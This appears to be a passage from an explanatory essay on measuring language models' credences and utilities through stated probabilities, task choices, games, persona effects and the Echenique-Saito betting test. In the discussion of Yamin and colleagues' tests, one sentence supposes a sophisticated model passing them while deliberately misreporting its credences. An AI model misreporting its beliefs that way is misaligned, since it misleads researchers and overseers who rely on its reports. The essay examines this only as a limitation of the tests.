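All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability moved the models towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. It clearly did in nine combinations. Six others were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and Llama on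 the fever task violated even the weaker version. Neither test requires the researcher to know the model's utilities.

The failures may have occurred because the model reported its credence in one session and made its decision in another. If it reaches a credence of 0.3 in the first session and 0.5 in the second, it will diagnose more readily in the second, and its decision will contain information that the credence reported in the first lacks. The model could still be acting on its own credence within each session. Passing the tests would not have proved much either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that chose both its probabilities and its actions at random would pass the first test, and that a sophisticated model could pass both while deliberately misreporting its credences.

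Stated probabilities can also help researchers infer a model's utilities from its decisions, as in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). Suppose a model starts to diagnose an illness when its stated probability of that illness reaches 20%. If that is its credence, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. But if its credence at that point is 40%, it treats a missed case as only one and a half times as bad. The researchers tried other ways of asking for the probabilities and found no significant change in their results. This makes random error less of a worry, but it does not rule out a bias common to all the ways of asking.

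### When the model has to do what it chose

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models state in reply to general questions with their choices in concrete scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that the choices in this and other studies had no consequences for the models. In its own experiments, 20 models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a short and a long version of the same task and then carried out the version it chose.

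The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, which a general preference for short outputs would not explain. But a model that had learned from its training text how people feel about tedious work might behave the same way, and this could also explain why all 20 models had similar preferences over occupational tasks. Because the model has to do the work, its choice is part of the behaviour a developer needs to predict, but this doesn't show that a long task has disutility for the model.

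Games provide another test. Economists and psychologists often measure how much people care about others by asking them to make one-off decisions about payoffs, and in experiments with people, the answers have correlated with behaviour in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether this holds for language models by estimating how much weight they gave to their partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, first from standard questions and then from strategic choices.

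Every model gave the environment a high weight when answering the questions, but the weights estimated from the games were substantially lower. The models also gave their partner's payoff more weight in the questions than in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

A difference like this can reverse a prediction. Suppose one move earns the model 10 points and does 8 points of damage to the environment, while another earns 6 and does no damage. If the model gives the environment a weight of 0.8, the first move is worth $10 - 6.4 = 3.6$ and the second is worth 6, so the model should choose the second. If the weight is 0.2, the first move is worth $10 - 1.6 = 8.4$, so the model should choose the first.

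The gap doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because what people say they prefer also differs from what they choose. Choices in a game depend on expectations as well as preferences, so a model that cares about its partner may still act selfishly if it thinks the partner will. But utilities taken from a questionnaire are not a reliable guide to how a model will play.

### Model, persona or session?

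If a credence or utility attributed to a model stops predicting its behavior when the prompt changes, the attribution may still be true of something smaller, such as a persona. It is reasonable to attribute a credence or utility to the largest unit whose behavior it keeps predicting. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, fitted utilities changed little with typing errors or translation but greatly with the persona, so they are better attributed to a persona than to the model's weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites other research in which persona prompts substantially influenced models' expressed preferences.

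For credences, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers a way to separate the weights from the session. The researchers had a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and DeepSeek V3.2 start reasoning about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each of these beginnings several times independently and asked for a probability. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between different beginnings and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among continuations of the same one, the share that depends on the beginning is

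$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

This was typically about 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's answers about one case came from the reasoning at the start of the session. Probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same beginning, though those from a different beginning usually still had some predictive value. The weights therefore seem to determine a rough credence, which the reasoning in a session can shift. If a model's probabilities average 0.4 across sessions but its reasoning in one session leads it to 0.6, we should expect it to accept an even bet in that session that it would refuse in most others.

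This experiment also partly answers the worry that the features of a case explain why probabilities predict decisions. Two branches of reasoning about the same patient use the same medical facts, so those facts can't explain why a branch's own probabilities predict its decisions better than another branch's do. The written reasoning might explain this, since a branch's probability and decision both come after the same text. A sentence such as "this player is probably the werewolf" could produce both answers without any further state inside the network.

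A persona could change a model's utilities without changing its credences. Suppose a researcher asks a model about the same patient twice, once as a cautious doctor and once as an administrator who wants to save money. If both personas give a 15% chance of kidney disease but only the doctor orders a test, one credence with two sets of utilities explains the answers well. If the probability changes too, the researcher can't so easily attribute the credence to the model's weights. Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, so researchers need to measure the credence again under each persona.

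### One credence and one utility together

A system can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences without using one credence and one utility function to make its choices. To test whether it does use them, Andrews proposes applying a theorem that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The system receives a budget to spend on tickets, each of which pays £1 in one possible state of the world. The researcher varies the prices and the budget and records what the system buys.

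Suppose a system states a probability of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, and makes these purchases:

| | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £10 | £20 |
| Price of a rain ticket | 60p | 40p |
| Price of a dry-weather ticket | 40p | 60p |
| Rain tickets bought | 12 | 14 |
| Dry-weather tickets bought | 7 | 24 |

The stated probabilities add up to 1, so no Dutch book is possible. The purchases also pass Afriat's test. On the second offer, the system chose the second basket when it could have bought the first for £9, so it prefers the second. Its choice on the first offer doesn't contradict this preference, because the second basket would have cost £18, which was more than the system had.

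But no single credence in rain fits both purchases, assuming that an extra pound is never worth more to the system when it already has more money. On the first offer, the system bought more rain tickets than dry-weather tickets, although rain tickets cost 60p and dry-weather tickets cost 40p. This makes sense only if its credence in rain is at least 0.6, because at any lower credence it could raise its expected utility by moving some money from rain tickets to dry-weather tickets. By the same reasoning, the second purchase requires a credence in dry weather of at least 0.6, so its credence in rain can be at most 0.4.

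Echenique and Saito's condition covers any number of states and offers. Take any series of $n$ comparisons, each between a larger and a smaller payoff that the system bought, such that each state and each offer appears equally often on the larger side and the smaller side. In the first comparison, let $q_1$ be the price of the ticket behind the larger payoff and $r_1$ the price of the ticket behind the smaller one, and so on up to $q_n$ and $r_n$. The prices must then satisfy

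$$\frac{q_1}{r_1} \times \frac{q_2}{r_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{q_n}{r_n} \le 1.$$

In the example, 12 is more than 7 on the first offer and 24 is more than 14 on the second. The product is $(60/40) \times (60/40) = 2.25$, so the system fails the condition. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases meet it exactly when one set of credences, all above zero, and one utility function for money can explain them all. The utility function must increase with money, and each extra pound must add no more utility than the one before. A computer can check the condition with a linear program.

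Andrews adds a measure of how badly a system fails. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number $e$ between 0 and 1. The score is the largest $e$ at which the purchases pass, so a score of 1 means they fit the theory. The system in the example scores $7/12$, or about 0.58.

Failing the test is not necessarily irrational, because money may be worth more in one state than in another. Someone who needs £12 for a taxi when it rains, and has little use for more than that, could make both purchases with a credence of 0.5. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows for this, but in that version choices alone no longer determine the credence, as with the two interpreters of the umbrella agent.

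A system can also pass the test while revealing very little about its credence, as it would if it always bought equal numbers of both tickets. And because the test uses only purchases, a system could pass while stating a probability that its purchases rule out. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the stated probability with the range of credences that fits the purchases.

Andrews wrote in August 2026 that tests of this kind on data from language models "appear not to exist", although Dembo and colleagues have run them on people's portfolio choices. He regards Yamin and colleagues' results as a hint that models might fail. To test a language model, researchers would need to give it a fixed role, make each offer in a separate session and use a wide range of prices. They could fit credences and utilities to its choices in half of the offers and use them to predict what it buys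 in the other half. They could then compare the results with rival predictions, including one that the model spends equally on every ticket.
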